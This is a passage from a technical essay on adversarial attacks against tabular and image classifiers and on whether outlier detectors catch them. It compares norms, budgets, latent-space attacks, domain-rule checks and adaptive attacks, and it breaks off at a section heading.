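Attacks usually clip features to their permitted range, here 0 to 1, which shortens the perturbations of fixed-budget attacks. On Higgs with logistic regression, an FGSM step with a budget of 0.3 would be 1.59 long without clipping, but the average was 1.29, so clipping removed about a third of the squared length. Clipping keeps each value possible but does nothing to preserve the relations between columns.

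For a minimal-perturbation attack, clipping has the opposite effect. If one feature is already at its limit, the others must change more to compensate. For example, if the weights are 2, 2 and 1 and one of the features with weight 2 can't change, the smallest l2 change grows by 34%, from m/3 to m/√5. DeepFool calculates each step without the limits and clips afterwards, whereas FAB includes the limits in the calculation.

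One-hot columns make the l-infinity attacks on logistic regression look especially distant. On Adult, FGSM changed 43% of the 105 columns and moved rows by an average distance of 1.96. The six numerical features could account for at most 14% of the squared distance, so at least 86% came from fractional values in the one-hot columns, such as 0.3 for "married".

How much these fractions add to the squared distance depends on how rare the category is. For a category that contains one row in 200, raising its column from 0 to 0.3 adds about 18, ignoring correlations with other columns. Raising it to 1, which moves the person into that category, would add about 200. The detector therefore rates the impossible fractional row as closer to the data than the rare but valid one.

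Rounding each categorical feature to its largest column would undo all of these changes, because with a budget of 0.3 the original category keeps a value of at least 0.7 and no other category can exceed 0.3. Rounding would shrink the distance and probably also remove some of the attack's successes. He and colleagues say that attacks on one-hot data mostly change the numerical features because actually switching categories takes a large change, with an l2 length of √2.

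### Image studies compare unequal lengths

A common l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and a common l2 budget is 0.5. With 3,072 features, the l-infinity budget allows a Euclidean length of

(8/255) × √3072 = 1.74

This is about 3.5 times the l2 budget. An l-infinity budget of about 2.3/255 would allow the same length as an l2 budget of 0.5.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) tested eight detectors on PGD with both of the common budgets. Six caught more of the l-infinity examples and two caught fewer. For one detector the detection rate was 14% for l2 and 57% for l-infinity. But changing the l2 budget alone from 0.25 to 0.5 had effects of a similar size, raising one detection rate from 31% to 78% and lowering another from 74% to 45%. (The first detector's false positive rate hardly changed, and the second's stayed the same.)

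A larger budget doesn't always make detection easier. *MEAD* (2022), a framework for evaluating detectors, includes PGD attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes. One detector's ROC-AUC against these attacks rose from 59.2% at a budget of 5 to 87.9% at 20, then fell to 72.3% at 40.

Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, argue that the norm itself leaves a detectable trace. They measured input sensitivity, the length of the loss gradient at the input, and found that it was much higher for l2 adversarial images than for clean ones. They also tested other detectors, including the likelihood test from PixelDefend and the Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's hidden layers. The ROC-AUCs on CIFAR-10 were:

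| Attack | PixelDefend likelihood | Hidden-layer Mahalanobis | Input sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99% | 83% | 95% |
| PGD | 99% | 76% | 86% |
| DeepFool | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78% | 93% | 98% |

The likelihood test, which works on the pixels, ranks the attacks in the same order as the outlier rates on tabular data, but the hidden-layer detector reverses that order. The reversal probably comes from the effect Feinman and colleagues saw with BIM, since a fixed-budget attack continues well into the wrong class and a minimal attack stops between the classes.

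Li, Wang and Wu attribute the high sensitivity of the l2 examples to their closeness to the decision boundary, where the gradient is large. The examples are close to the boundary because the attacks minimise the perturbation. A minimal l-infinity attack would also stop near the boundary, and an l2 attack with a large fixed budget would go past it. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of minimisation, because all their l2 attacks minimised the perturbation, while their l-infinity attacks, FGSM and PGD, used a fixed budget.

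### A comparison that would isolate the norm

Separating the effect of the norm from the effect of the budget requires four attacks, a minimal and a fixed-budget version in each norm. The ten independent features from before show how this comparison might look. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 away in Euclidean distance, the norm factor is 1.25, and the attack's direction is unrelated to the row's starting point. The fixed l-infinity budget is 0.3, and the fixed l2 budget is 0.95, which allows the same maximum Euclidean length.

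| | l2 norm | l-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbation | 8% outliers | 10% outliers |
| Fixed budget | 100% outliers | 100% outliers |

Here the norm changes the outlier rate by at most two percentage points, while the budget changes it by 90 or more. Comparing only a minimal l2 attack with a fixed-budget l-infinity attack, as the benchmark does, would give outlier rates of 8% and 100% and make the norm seem responsible for the difference. Results on real data could differ, particularly if the model ignores some narrow columns.

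A fair test would use only rows that the model classified correctly and that all four attacks succeeded on. It would apply the same clipping and rounding to each attack, and report the clean outlier rate on the same rows. The fixed budgets could be matched by length, as above, or by success rate, and it would be worth doing both because the results can differ. The attacks also need separate tuning. When Croce and Hein searched for the best PGD step sizes, they settled on a tenth of the budget for l-infinity and a quarter for l2.

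No published study appears to have run all four attacks and scored them with an outlier detector, on either tabular or image data. Several have run part of the comparison. Croce and Hein ran minimal attacks in both norms but used no detector. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack in several norms while keeping its goal the same. Its detector attacks each input again and measures how far the second attack has to move it, which tests how close the input is to the decision boundary rather than to the data.

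*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) ran PGD in both norms on CIFAR-10. It set the l2 budget at 0.6, the first value tested that reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Its detector, which measures inconsistencies between a network's layers, had a ROC-AUC of 98.05% for l2 and 99.47% for l-infinity. *USAD* also tested fixed-budget attacks in both norms, and two of its statistical tests detected groups of 50 l2 examples almost perfectly once the budget was large enough. Neither result suggests that l2 examples are hard to detect when the attack has a large budget.

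He et al. have tested minimal l2 and fixed-budget l-infinity attacks on tabular data, and have published their code and trained models. The other half of the comparison would require running a minimal l-infinity attack, such as FAB, and PGD with an l2 budget on the same models and rows.

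## Do attacks built to follow the data produce fewer outliers?

None of the five attacks compared so far has a term that keeps the altered row close to the rest of the data. In 2025, He and colleagues tried to do this with an attack that alters a compressed representation of each row instead of the row itself. It had lower outlier rates than FGSM and PGD on four of six datasets and higher on the other two. But those rates come from a detector built on the attack's own generative model, and the attack did much worse against a separate detector.

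### Do ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold?

The case for such attacks rests on the claim that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated the images by moving, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, so every valid image corresponds to a letter, a font and a transformation. They ran PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, stopped it as soon as the prediction changed, and then searched for the closest image that the generator could produce. The closest image was almost always the original, so the perturbations had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They found the same result on real handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold from each image's 50 nearest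 neighbours.

Stutz and colleagues also built adversarial examples on the manifold, by changing a generator's inputs instead of the pixels. These were much harder to find, and they behaved like ordinary mistakes. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the on-manifold attack's success rate fell along with the classifier's test error, while the success rate of ordinary PGD hardly changed.

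Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found errors on the data manifold in an artificial problem. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.3. A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they ran PGD, returning each step to the sphere, they found misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18 from their starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

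Gilmer and colleagues proved that, on a sphere, even rare errors must be close to most points. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10 and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance.

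This may not extend far to real data. On handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59, whereas a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force the errors to be that close. The on-manifold errors aren't inevitable on the spheres either. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that classified both spheres perfectly, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors there, even under attack, with a modest amount of training data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere results a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

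*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, argues that ordinary attacks leave the manifold because training first brings the decision boundary very close to it and then bends the boundary into shallow dimples around the training examples. On this account, the shortest way across the boundary is straight off the manifold. In line with this, the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then stopped falling.

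Their experiment on the parts of l2 perturbations along and away from the manifold, which they approximated with an autoencoder, gave these results.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| How many times as far an on-manifold attack must go | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
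| Share of the effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |

The second row weakens the case that adversarial directions are special. If a manifold has k dimensions in a space of n, the ratio for a random direction is about √(n/k), so almost any direction leaves the manifold when k is much smaller than n. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the adversarial perturbations left the manifold more sharply than random ones would.

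The last two rows add little independent evidence, because both follow from the first if the model is roughly linear. If the ratio is R, an attack confined to the manifold has to go R times as far as an ordinary one, and the on-manifold part of an ordinary perturbation produces 1/R² of the perturbation's effect. The predicted shares are 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured ones.

The findings are compatible. An ordinary attack on images usually leaves the manifold because most directions lead off it, and an attack confined to the manifold can still succeed if the classifier makes mistakes there. It is less certain that ordinary attacks on tables usually leave the manifold. The six datasets in He and colleagues' latent-space study have between 8 and 86 columns, whereas images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the manifold may not have many fewer dimensions than the table has columns.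 It is easier to accept that attacks confined to the manifold can succeed on tables, since models of tabular data often misclassify 10% or more of ordinary rows.

### Shifting a record's latent code

He et al. use a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is an autoencoder whose training also pulls the compressed rows, called latent codes, towards a standard normal distribution, so that nearby codes should decode to similar rows. He et al. add a small classifier that takes the codes as input, which encourages the VAE to keep the codes of different classes apart.

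The attack has three steps.

1. Encode the record as a latent code z.
2. Find a shift δ that changes the model's prediction for the decoded record while staying short.
3. Decode z + δ to get the altered record, choosing the most probable category for each categorical feature.

The second step adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + λ · max(margin, 0)

where the margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The final step rules out fractional categories, so nobody ends up 30% married.

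The original Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a suitable weight λ for each input, whereas He and colleagues fix λ at 1. If the shortest successful shift has a squared length greater than λ times the original margin, leaving the record unchanged gives a lower loss than fooling the model. The attack therefore tends to fail on the records that need the longest shifts, which probably lowers both its success rate and its outlier rate. In a test on Adult, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the average shift length from 0.45 to 0.85.

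Encoding and decoding a record also changes it, even before the attack alters anything. The VAE reconstructed 98.6% of categorical values correctly on Adult but only 74% on German Credit, so about three of an applicant's eleven categorical features would change. Its errors on German Credit's numerical features were typically about half a standard deviation.

This may explain why He and colleagues failed to make the attack change fewer features. On Adult it changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 features, and none of their penalties brought the average below 4.4. Four of the 12 features are numerical, and a decoder will rarely reproduce any of them exactly. If all four always change, the attack itself changes less than one category per record on average, so penalizing the number of changed features can't reduce it much.

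### Results on six datasets

He et al. attacked a multilayer perceptron, a soft decision tree (one with probabilistic splits) and TabTransformer. They used about 150 test rows from German Credit and about 500 from each of the other datasets. Besides FGSM and PGD, they ran two older attacks in the same latent space, a latent-space version of PGD and DeltaZ, which tries to flip the sign of the latent coordinates that separate two classes. The table gives success rates and outlier rates against the multilayer perceptron.

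| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | PGD in latent space | He and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% / 78.2% | 95.8% / 78.2% | 59.2% / 79.4% | 51.0% / 16.5% |
| Phishing | 94.6% / 100% | 96.8% / 100% | 93.0% / 77.4% | 98.0% / 17.8% |
| Covertype | 92.4% / 100% | 95.0% / 100% | 85.1% / 46.3% | 88.7% / 36.1% |
| German Credit | 98.7% / 78.0% | 89.5% / 21.3% | 18.1% / 7.4% | 9.4% / 0% |
| Electricity | 59.6% / 0% | 62.6% / 0% | 73.2% / 9.3% | 80.2% / 3.0% |
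| PenDigits | 77.0% / 0% | 85.4% / 0.5% | 66.0% / 6.4% | 90.8% / 5.5% |

The new attack produced far fewer outliers than FGSM and PGD on Phishing, Covertype and Adult. It succeeded about as often as they did on Phishing and Covertype, but only about half as often on Adult. On German Credit, all the latent attacks mostly failed, with success rates between 6% and 18% across the three models. He et al. attribute the failures to the dataset having only 1,000 rows, too few to train a good VAE.

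Latent attacks do not always have lower outlier rates. On Electricity and PenDigits, FGSM and PGD produced almost no outliers against any of the three models, while He and colleagues' latent attack produced between 2% and 9%.

PGD in latent space still had an outlier rate of 79.4% on Adult, so working in latent space isn't enough to keep the rate low. Comparing PGD with the new attack has the same problem as comparing l-infinity and l2 attacks, because PGD could move each of the 16 latent coordinates by 0.5, for a total length of up to 2, while the new attack looks for a short shift. PGD's sign steps may also push codes far along latent coordinates that hardly vary in the data. But on Covertype, moving PGD into latent space cut its outlier rate from 100% to 46%, and the new attack only lowered it further to 36%.

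FGSM's 100% outlier rates may be partly due to rounding. He et al. represent categories as whole numbers and round them after an input-space attack. With a budget of 0.5, a binary feature can land exactly halfway between its two values. The Phishing dataset has 28 binary features, so FGSM might change none of them or many at once, depending on how the code rounds halves.

### Scoring the attack with its own autoencoder

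He and colleagues compute the outlier rate in the latent space of the VAE that the attack uses, from the distance between the shifted code z + δ and the average training code. This makes the test circular, because the attack keeps δ short, which limits how far the code can move from an ordinary starting point, and the detector then checks that the code isn't too far from the average.

The detector also scores the code rather than the decoded record that the target model receives, so the score doesn't change if the decoder turns an ordinary code into an unusual record. On German Credit, the outlier rate against the multilayer perceptron was 0%, although the VAE gets about a quarter of the categories wrong.

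An encoder can also make a row altered in input space look normal in latent space. In the earlier example of a linear autoencoder, the row (1.5, −1.5), a large loan with a small repayment, gets a latent code of 0, the centre of the latent space. A latent detector therefore gives it the best possible score, even though its squared Mahalanobis distance in the original table is 45.

The missing square in the printed rule raises the threshold for Adult's 16 latent dimensions from 5.1 to 26.3, and we can't tell from the published rates which threshold the code used. On Electricity and PenDigits, the new attack's rates are close to the 5% that a correct rule should give on ordinary Gaussian codes. But on Electricity, the same detector flagged none of the roughly 300 successful FGSM examples against each model, although we would expect about 15 at a 5% false alarm rate. The printed formula covers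 only shifted latent codes, so He and colleagues may have scored the input-space attacks differently. Their released code should show how they scored each attack, and someone could also use it to measure the clean outlier rate, which the paper doesn't report.

### Why FGSM has no outliers on Electricity

In He and colleagues' *TabAttackBench*, the detector flagged 64–100% of FGSM's examples on Electricity at a budget of 0.3, whereas the latent-space study reports 0% at a budget of 0.5. The two studies differ in almost everything that affects the rate.

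| | *TabAttackBench* | Latent-space study |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical features | Scaled to run from 0 to 1 | Scaled to a standard deviation of 1 |
| FGSM's budget | 0.3, at least 0.6 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
| Categories | One-hot columns, which can become fractional | Whole numbers, rounded after the attack |
| Where the detector measures distance | The table's own columns | Eight latent dimensions |

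The larger number is the smaller budget. A feature that runs from 0 to 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so a change of 0.3 is always at least 0.6 standard deviations, and usually much more. (The 2025 paper describes its budget as 50% of each feature's range, but that doesn't fit the scaling it reports.)

The smaller budget could explain most of the difference, but probably not all of it. Electricity has seven numerical features. If they were independent and Gaussian, moving each by half a standard deviation would raise the outlier rate of a correctly calibrated detector from 5% to about 12%, and correlations would usually raise it further. A rate of exactly 0% therefore requires a lenient threshold or an encoder whose output barely reflects the changes. Whether FGSM produces outliers on Electricity therefore depends on the scaling and the detector.

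### The in-distribution success rate

He and colleagues combine success and stealth in the in-distribution success rate (IDSR):

IDSR = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

As printed, both rates are averages over all attacked rows, so their product equals the share of rows that fool the model and pass the detector only if the two events are independent. Suppose 60% of attacked rows fool the model and the detector flags 40%. The formula gives 36%, but the true share could be anywhere from 20%, if the detector flags only rows that fool the model, to 60%, if it flags only rows that don't.

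This problem does not seem to affect the published figures. Against the multilayer perceptron on Adult, the new attack fooled the model on 255 of 500 rows (51.0%). Its outlier rate of 16.5% matches 42 out of 255, and no whole number of rows out of 500 gives that figure. He and colleagues must therefore have computed the outlier rate among the successes only, which makes the product exact. The other 213 successes are 42.6% of the 500 rows, which matches the reported IDSR.

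By this measure, the new attack beat both FGSM and PGD in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. It lost on German Credit with all three models and on PenDigits with the soft decision tree. But a higher IDSR doesn't always mean fewer outliers. On Electricity, the new attack produced more outliers than FGSM but had a higher IDSR because it succeeded more often. When a detector flags no outliers, the IDSR equals the success rate.

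### What an independent detector found

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, tested He and colleagues' attack with an isolation forest, a detector that doesn't depend on the VAE. They trained it on unaltered rows and ran it on the successful adversarial examples from several attacks, combining the results from five target models.

They also proposed their own attack, LCSA. It learns which columns depend on which others, and when it changes one column, it also updates the columns that depend on it. For example, raising an applicant's income would also change the applicant's tax bracket. LCSA limits how much less likely the altered row may be than the original under the learned model. The table compares LCSA with PGD, He and colleagues' attack, and CaFA, which finds rules in the data and makes altered rows obey them.

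| Dataset | PGD | He and colleagues' attack | CaFA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 70% | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| LCLD (loans) | 58% | 59% | 21% | 10% |
| WiDS (intensive care) | 90% | 93% | 63% | 34% |
| Malware | 75% | 55% | 40% | 23% |
| CTU (network traffic) | 98% | 80% | 74% | 53% |

The VAE attack by He et al. produced clearly fewer outliers than PGD on URL and Malware and slightly more on LCLD and WiDS. The CTU results are weak evidence, because PGD hardly lowered any model's accuracy there and so presumably had very few successful examples to score. CaFA produced fewer outliers than the VAE attack on all five datasets, so explicit rules kept rows closer to the data than the learned latent space did.

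The URL dataset comes from the same collection of 11,430 web addresses as He and colleagues' Phishing dataset. He and colleagues' latent detector flagged 8–18% of the attack's successes, while Zhou and colleagues' isolation forest flagged 48%. The two studies differ in their target models and number of features, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many ordinary rows their forest flags. Even so, the large gap suggests that the latent detector's rates were too low.

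Zhou and colleagues also created data with a known manifold, as Stutz and colleagues had done with fonts. In one four-column dataset, apart from a little noise, the second column is twice the first, and the third is the second plus half the first. They measured how far the altered rows departed from these equations. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the average error was 1.42 for PGD, 1.28 for He and colleagues' attack and 0.14 for LCSA. Across all four artificial datasets, the VAE attack's error was only 7–11% lower than PGD's.

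The size of the latent space may be part of the reason. The smallest VAE in He and colleagues' study has eight latent dimensions. If Zhou and colleagues kept that setting, their latent space had twice as many dimensions as the table had columns, and nothing then forces the decoder to produce only rows that satisfy the equations. The same concern applies to Electricity in the original study, with eight columns and eight latent dimensions.

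LCSA's results need some caution too, because its developers chose the tests and ran the competing attacks with mostly default settings. But the isolation forest isn't part of LCSA, so LCSA's low outlier rates on that test aren't circular like the latent ones. The VAE attack is the only generative attack Zhou and colleagues test, though they mention a diffusion model for tables among earlier generative approaches.

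### Has the record changed class?

An attack that follows the data may succeed by turning a record into a real member of another class. The model's new prediction is then correct and should not count as an error.

Stutz and colleagues' definition of an on-manifold adversarial example excludes such cases, because it requires the example to still be more likely to belong to its original class than to any other under the true data distribution. They enforce this by training a separate generator for each class, so a generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s. The problem can't arise on the concentric spheres, because the radius determines the class and Gilmer and colleagues' attack doesn't change the radius.

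Some theoretical results lack this safeguard. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all its points are close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. This is true even when the boundary is correct, so a nearby point across it may really belong to the other class.

He and colleagues train one VAE for all classes. They argue that the VAE doesn't need to know the class because the attack doesn't target a particular wrong class. But their added classifier separates the latent space into groups by class, and a shift that changes the prediction may move a record from one group to another. DeltaZ does nearly this by design, and on Phishing its outlier rate was 2–4%, compared with 8–18% for He and colleagues' attack.

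Neither the outlier rate nor the IDSR accounts for how far an attack moves a record from the original. Suppose an "attack" replaces every record with a genuine one from the other class. A model that is 85% accurate will label 85% of the replacements correctly, and each of those counts as a success because the label differs from the original record's. If the detector flags 5% of them, as it would ordinary rows, the IDSR is about 81%. The highest IDSR that any attack achieved on Adult was 50%. Only a limit on the distance from the original record would rule out such replacements.

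On images, perturbations that stay on the manifold seem to move examples towards a real change of class. Those of Shamir and colleagues opened the loops of an 8 to make it look like a 2, and shortened a plane's wings and recoloured it to resemble a bird. PenDigits would allow a similar check on tabular data. Its rows record the path of a pen, so drawing the altered rows would show how many 4s had become readable 9s.

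Zhou and colleagues' artificial data allow an even simpler test, because a formula computes each row's true label from its columns. LCSA counts an attack as successful whenever the model's prediction differs from the original label, even if the attack also changed the record's true class. Recomputing the label after the attack would separate those cases from the model's errors.

How much a change of class matters depends on what the label describes. In Ballet and colleagues' scenario of a falsified loan application, the label is whether the customer will repay. False numbers on the form don't change that, so the bank has still made a mistake, even if the form now looks exactly like a good customer's. If the altered row instead represents a different applicant, or the same applicant after really paying off some debt, the new prediction may be right.

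## Does a low outlier rate mean that an attack would go unnoticed?

A low outlier rate means that one detector, at one threshold, classified most of an attack's rows as normal. The attack could still be easy to spot, because the rows may break rules that the detector doesn't check. Attackers can also design their changes to evade a particular detector, and human reviewers may look for other things.

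### What speaks for the measure

Computing the outlier rate takes only the training rows and a few lines of code, while most alternatives need someone who knows the subject. In their 2024 study, He and colleagues checked the feasibility of altered values on only one of five datasets, Diabetes, because they lacked the background knowledge to set limits for the others. They also left out an attack that takes a list of domain rules as input, because they had no such list for their data.

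The outlier rate also catches broken correlations that norms miss, such as a large loan with a small repayment.

Researchers in the neighbouring field of counterfactual explanations rely on the same idea. These explanations are altered rows that show someone what would have changed a model's decision, such as requesting a smaller loan. *CONFEX* (2025), a method for generating them, uses the local outlier factor to measure their plausibility.

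The outlier rate is most convincing when we read it literally, as the share of an attack's rows that a particular detector flags. If a bank checked incoming applications with the same detector and threshold as a researcher, 95% of the rows from an attack with a 5% outlier rate would pass the check.

### Rows that look ordinary but can't exist

The COMPAS record mentioned earlier, in which DeepFool turned an 80-year-old into an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences, is also inconsistent, because its age-group column still had the value "Greater than 45". In a second record that He and colleagues print, DeepFool changed an 83-year-old to the same age and number of offences, but the age group also changed, to "Less than 25". He and colleagues attribute this match to coincidence, because DeepFool doesn't take relations between columns into account.

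An outlier detector would probably flag both records because 38 offences is so extreme, but it could easily miss a smaller contradiction. Suppose ages are Gaussian with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 12, and a second column records whether the person is over 45. The two columns have a correlation of 0.70, and the 95% threshold is 5.99.

| Age | Second column | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Flagged? | Possible? |
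|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Over 45 | 4.4 | No | Yes |
| 44 | Over 45 | 4.8 | No | No |
| 18 | Over 45 | 19.5 | Yes | No |
| 70 | Over 45 | 8.5 | Yes | Yes |

The detector catches the gross contradiction, but it misses the impossible record of the 44-year-old and flags the genuine record of the 70-year-old. A covariance matrix describes how two columns vary together, and it can't represent a rule with a sharp cut-off.

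Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *Constrained Adaptive Attack* sets out four kinds of such rules: which features an attacker can't change, each feature's minimum and maximum, whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical, and numerical relations between features. In their loan dataset, LCLD, a loan must run for either 36 or 60 months, and an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts. If three-quarters of the loans run for 36 months, an impossible 48-month term is only 0.6 standard deviations from the average, while a valid 60-month term is 1.7 away.

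*TabularBench*, a benchmark by the same researchers (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy) for the robustness of neural networks on tabular data, describes how a working system could check each input against these rules and quarantine any that break one. An impossible row would then never reach the model, even if its Mahalanobis distance were ordinary.

The system may also calculate some columns itself. If a bank works out the monthly repayment from the amount and the term, an attacker can't choose the repayment separately. The row that reaches the model may then be more consistent than the row a researcher scored, and it may no longer fool the model.

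### How often do attacks break the rules?

The answer depends on what kind of rule is used to check the data. Attacks that treat every feature as continuous almost always break rules about data types. He and colleagues print six altered Diabetes rows, from three attacks on two patients, and all six have fractional ages, such as 32.69 years. Rounding would fix the ages but might also undo some of the attacks.

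He and colleagues also counted changes to features that they thought an attacker should leave alone. When DeepFool attacked the multilayer perceptron on Adult, it changed marital status in 17% of the 6,513 examples, race in 10% and sex in 5%. Against logistic regression it changed marital status in 7% and the other two in less than 1%. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner changed none of these features, but that was a side effect of one-hot encoding, because they had no mechanism for protecting them. (The counts for German Credit are identical to those for COMPAS, although the datasets have 200 and 1,443 test rows, so one set is probably a copying error.)

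The evidence about relations between features is indirect. Simonetto and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the altered row broke any rule, even if it fooled the model. They compared LowProFool, which ignores relations between features, with two versions of PGD that penalise broken rules, the older CPGD and their own CAPGD. CAPGD also repairs some broken relations and adapts its step size. The table gives the accuracy after each attack for four of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

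| Model and dataset | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN, loans | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| TabTransformer, phishing | 93.6% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| TabNet, intensive care | 79.7% | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% |
| TabNet, botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

LowProFool left the accuracy unchanged in 19 of the 20 combinations and lowered it by 0.3 percentage points in the other. The accuracy figures don't distinguish examples that broke a rule from valid ones that didn't fool the model, so they don't show that nearly all of LowProFool's examples broke a rule. Some of its failures may have been valid rows, since CPGD takes the rules into account and did little better.

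Attacks that obey the rules can also do harm. The botnet dataset has 360 rules, and CAPGD alone had no success on it. When Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD with an evolutionary search, TabNet's accuracy on the dataset fell from 96% to 0%, and every successful example satisfied all the rules.

### Adding a constraint check

Researchers can address this by reporting the share of attacked rows that fool the model, satisfy every known rule and pass the outlier detector. Reporting this share separately from the outlier rate also shows how many rows look statistically ordinary but are impossible.

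The check takes more work than computing an outlier rate because someone has to know the rules. After an extensive search, Simonetto and colleagues found only five public datasets that met their requirements, including that the relations between features be known or follow from the definitions. Those datasets have between 7 and 360 rules. For many of the tables used to compare attacks, the outlier rate may be the only practical test of whether the columns are still consistent with each other.

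Experts' rules can also be wrong. For the Diabetes dataset, He and colleagues give a range of 23.6 ± 7.5 mm for skin thickness and treat 31.1 mm as the maximum. If 7.5 mm is one standard deviation, as the notation suggests, about one person in six would exceed that limit. They also call a body mass index of 67.1 unrealistic, but a real patient in the dataset presumably had it, because LowProFool produced that value for both patients and never goes beyond the highest value in the data.

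Researchers should therefore report how often unaltered rows break the rules, just as they should report a detector's clean outlier rate.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The five attacks in *TabAttackBench* don't take the detector into account, so their outlier rates don't measure how well it would do against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the detector.

The best-known test of adaptive attacks is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner also defeated the MMD test. They examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial images. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detectors, and six of the ten were much less effective than their developers had believed. They then designed attacks for each detector, and all ten detectors failed. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three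 made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

A detector's results against attackers who didn't know about it were a poor guide to its results against attackers who did. One method, which trained the classifier to recognise adversarial images as an extra class, caught 98.5% of the unaware attacks on handwritten digits, but an attack adapted to the detector succeeded every time with perturbations only 10% longer. The kernel density score of Feinman and colleagues offered some protection on digits and none on CIFAR-10.

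Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty score did best. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the examples. A better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time, although the average perturbation on digits had to be 80% larger than without the detector. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

This difficulty is to be expected, because a useful detector has to pass most ordinary rows, including most of those that already have the prediction an attacker wants. Suppose a lender accepts 30% of applicants and its detector flags 5% of all ordinary applications. Even if the lender would have accepted every flagged application, 25% of all applications would still be both accepted and unflagged. The attacker needs only one of these to be close enough to reach.

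Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust up to a distance ε. This means that it classifies an unaltered input correctly without raising an alarm, and that for any change of at most ε it either still gives the right answer or raises an alarm. We could then build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never raises an alarm:

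1. Take the input, which someone may have changed by up to ε/2.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of it for a point that raises no alarm.
3. Return the label that the original classifier gives to that point.

The search always succeeds because the unaltered input is within the search range. Any point it finds is at most ε from the unaltered input, so its label must be correct. The search may be far too slow to run, which is why detection is only "nearly" as hard as classification. But the argument works for any distance, and for tabular data as well as images. Anyone who claims that a detector stops every attack within some distance is also claiming to have, in principle, a robust classifier at half that distance.

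Researchers have recently reported progress on robust detectors, mostly for images. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) describe even the best current detectors as highly susceptible to attack. Their detector, ROSS, adds random noise to many copies of an image, scores each copy, and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Under attack, its ROC-AUC was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. Adding more noise made it more robust but less accurate on unattacked images.

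Stoica and colleagues also found that some detectors resist attacks in only one direction. An attacker can make an image from outside the data distribution look ordinary, or make an ordinary image look like an outlier. Outlier rates concern only the first kind of attack, but the second could also matter because it would let an attacker overwhelm investigators with false alarms.

It is unclear how far these results apply to tables. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixels in an image, whereas the loan dataset in *TabularBench* has 28 features and nine rules linking them. No study appears to have measured how far an adaptive attack could lower the outlier rates in *TabAttackBench*.

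An outlier rate measured on a non-adaptive attack is still a valid description of that attack, and it can help researchers choose between existing attacks. To support a claim about security, researchers should also report the rate for an adaptive attack and how much larger its perturbations had to be. It also helps to report results from a detector that the attack wasn't designed around, as Zhou and colleagues did when they tested the latent-space attack with an isolation forest.

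### A high rate doesn't mean that defenders catch the attack
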